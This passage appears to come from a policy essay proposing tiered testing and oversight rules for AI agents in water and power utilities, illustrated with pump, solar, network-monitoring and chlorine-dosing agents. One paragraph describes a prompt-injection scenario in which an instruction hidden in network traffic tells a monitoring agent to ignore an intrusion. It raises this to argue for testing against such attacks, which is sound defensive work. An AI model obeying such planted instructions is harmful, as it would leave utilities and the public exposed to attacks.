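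It can also compare the cost of a delay with the cost of the faults a test might find. Suppose a pump agent would save $40,000 of electricity a year. A six-month test would cost $20,000 in lost savings and perhaps $30,000 in fees and staff time, or $50,000 in total. If an undetected fault would burst a water main and cause $1 million of damage, the test is worth its cost when it has more than a 5 per cent chance of finding such a fault. If the damage would be $50 million, the amount Bochman uses when asking who would pay for an AI's mistake, the chance need only exceed 0.1 per cent.

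These numbers are illustrative, and nobody appears to have measured how often tests find serious faults in infrastructure agents. But the calculation shows why a single rule for all agents would suit some of them badly. If an agent only reads network traffic, a false alarm wastes some staff time, and the utility would probably have missed the attacks that the agent misses even without it. A six-month test of such an agent would cost more than it saved.

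### A tiered rule

Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, by Bochman and five others, looks for a practical course between enthusiasm for AI and fear of it. One such course is to set the test according to whether the agent can change physical equipment and whether staff could reverse its worst mistake before it hurt anyone or interrupted an essential service.

The answers should depend on everything the agent's tools and passwords allow it to do, even if that goes beyond its assigned job. If staff act on its advice without an independent check, the advice should count as an action under the rule. The tiers below are an illustration, and the time limits are arbitrary.

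| Tier | Worst likely mistake | Condition for going live | Limits in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad information, with no route to equipment | No compulsory pass; a short trial on recorded data | Narrow access and a full log |
| 2 | A physical change that staff can reverse in time | A pass in simulation, then shadow mode | Small actions alone, with independent protection; approval lasts a year |
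| 3 | Physical harm that staff can't reverse in time | Tier 2 tests, plus real hardware and an outside evaluator | A person approves every action; approval lasts six months |

A network-monitoring agent at a rural water utility would be in tier 1 if it received data through a one-way link. It would move to a higher tier if the utility let it disconnect devices.

The solar agent would be in tier 2, because the utility can lower an export limit again and a relay disconnects the plants if the voltage rises too far. Without the relay, it would be in tier 3.

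An agent that sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant would start in tier 3. Too much chlorine can harm people, too little can let germs survive, and nobody can recall water that customers have already drunk. Bochman recommends physically capping the feed rate of any chemical that an AI system controls. That prevents a large overdose, but the plant would also need protection against too little chlorine. If the plant held treated water in a tank until an independent sensor had checked it, staff could correct a wrong dose before the water reached customers, and the agent could move to tier 2.

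Supporters of a universal test would object that a short trial is not enough for the monitoring agent, because an attacker could hide an instruction in the network traffic that tells the agent to ignore an intrusion. The trial should include such instructions, and the utility should keep its other defences so that, if the agent failed, the utility would be little worse off than it was without the agent.

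Lee might object to letting the solar agent skip hardware tests, since engineers would normally require them for a conventional controller. If nobody has measured how the inverters respond to commands, that objection is fair and the utility should add a hardware stage.

Someone who shares Nadella's view might spend less on testing the chlorine agent and more on its limits. The tiers partly allow this, because better protection moves an agent to a lower tier. But the plant may need much more chlorine after a storm washes mud into the river than on a dry day. Limits wide enough for both days allow a harmful mistake on either, so the agent's judgement still needs testing.

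The International Society of Automation's position would allow the monitoring agent to go live, and would allow the chlorine agent to do so as long as a person approves each dose. It would stop the solar agent from acting alone if the society counts a local power line as a high-consequence system. The utility might have an operator approve every request for the first year, and record how often the operator overrules the agent and whether meter readings later show that the operator was right.
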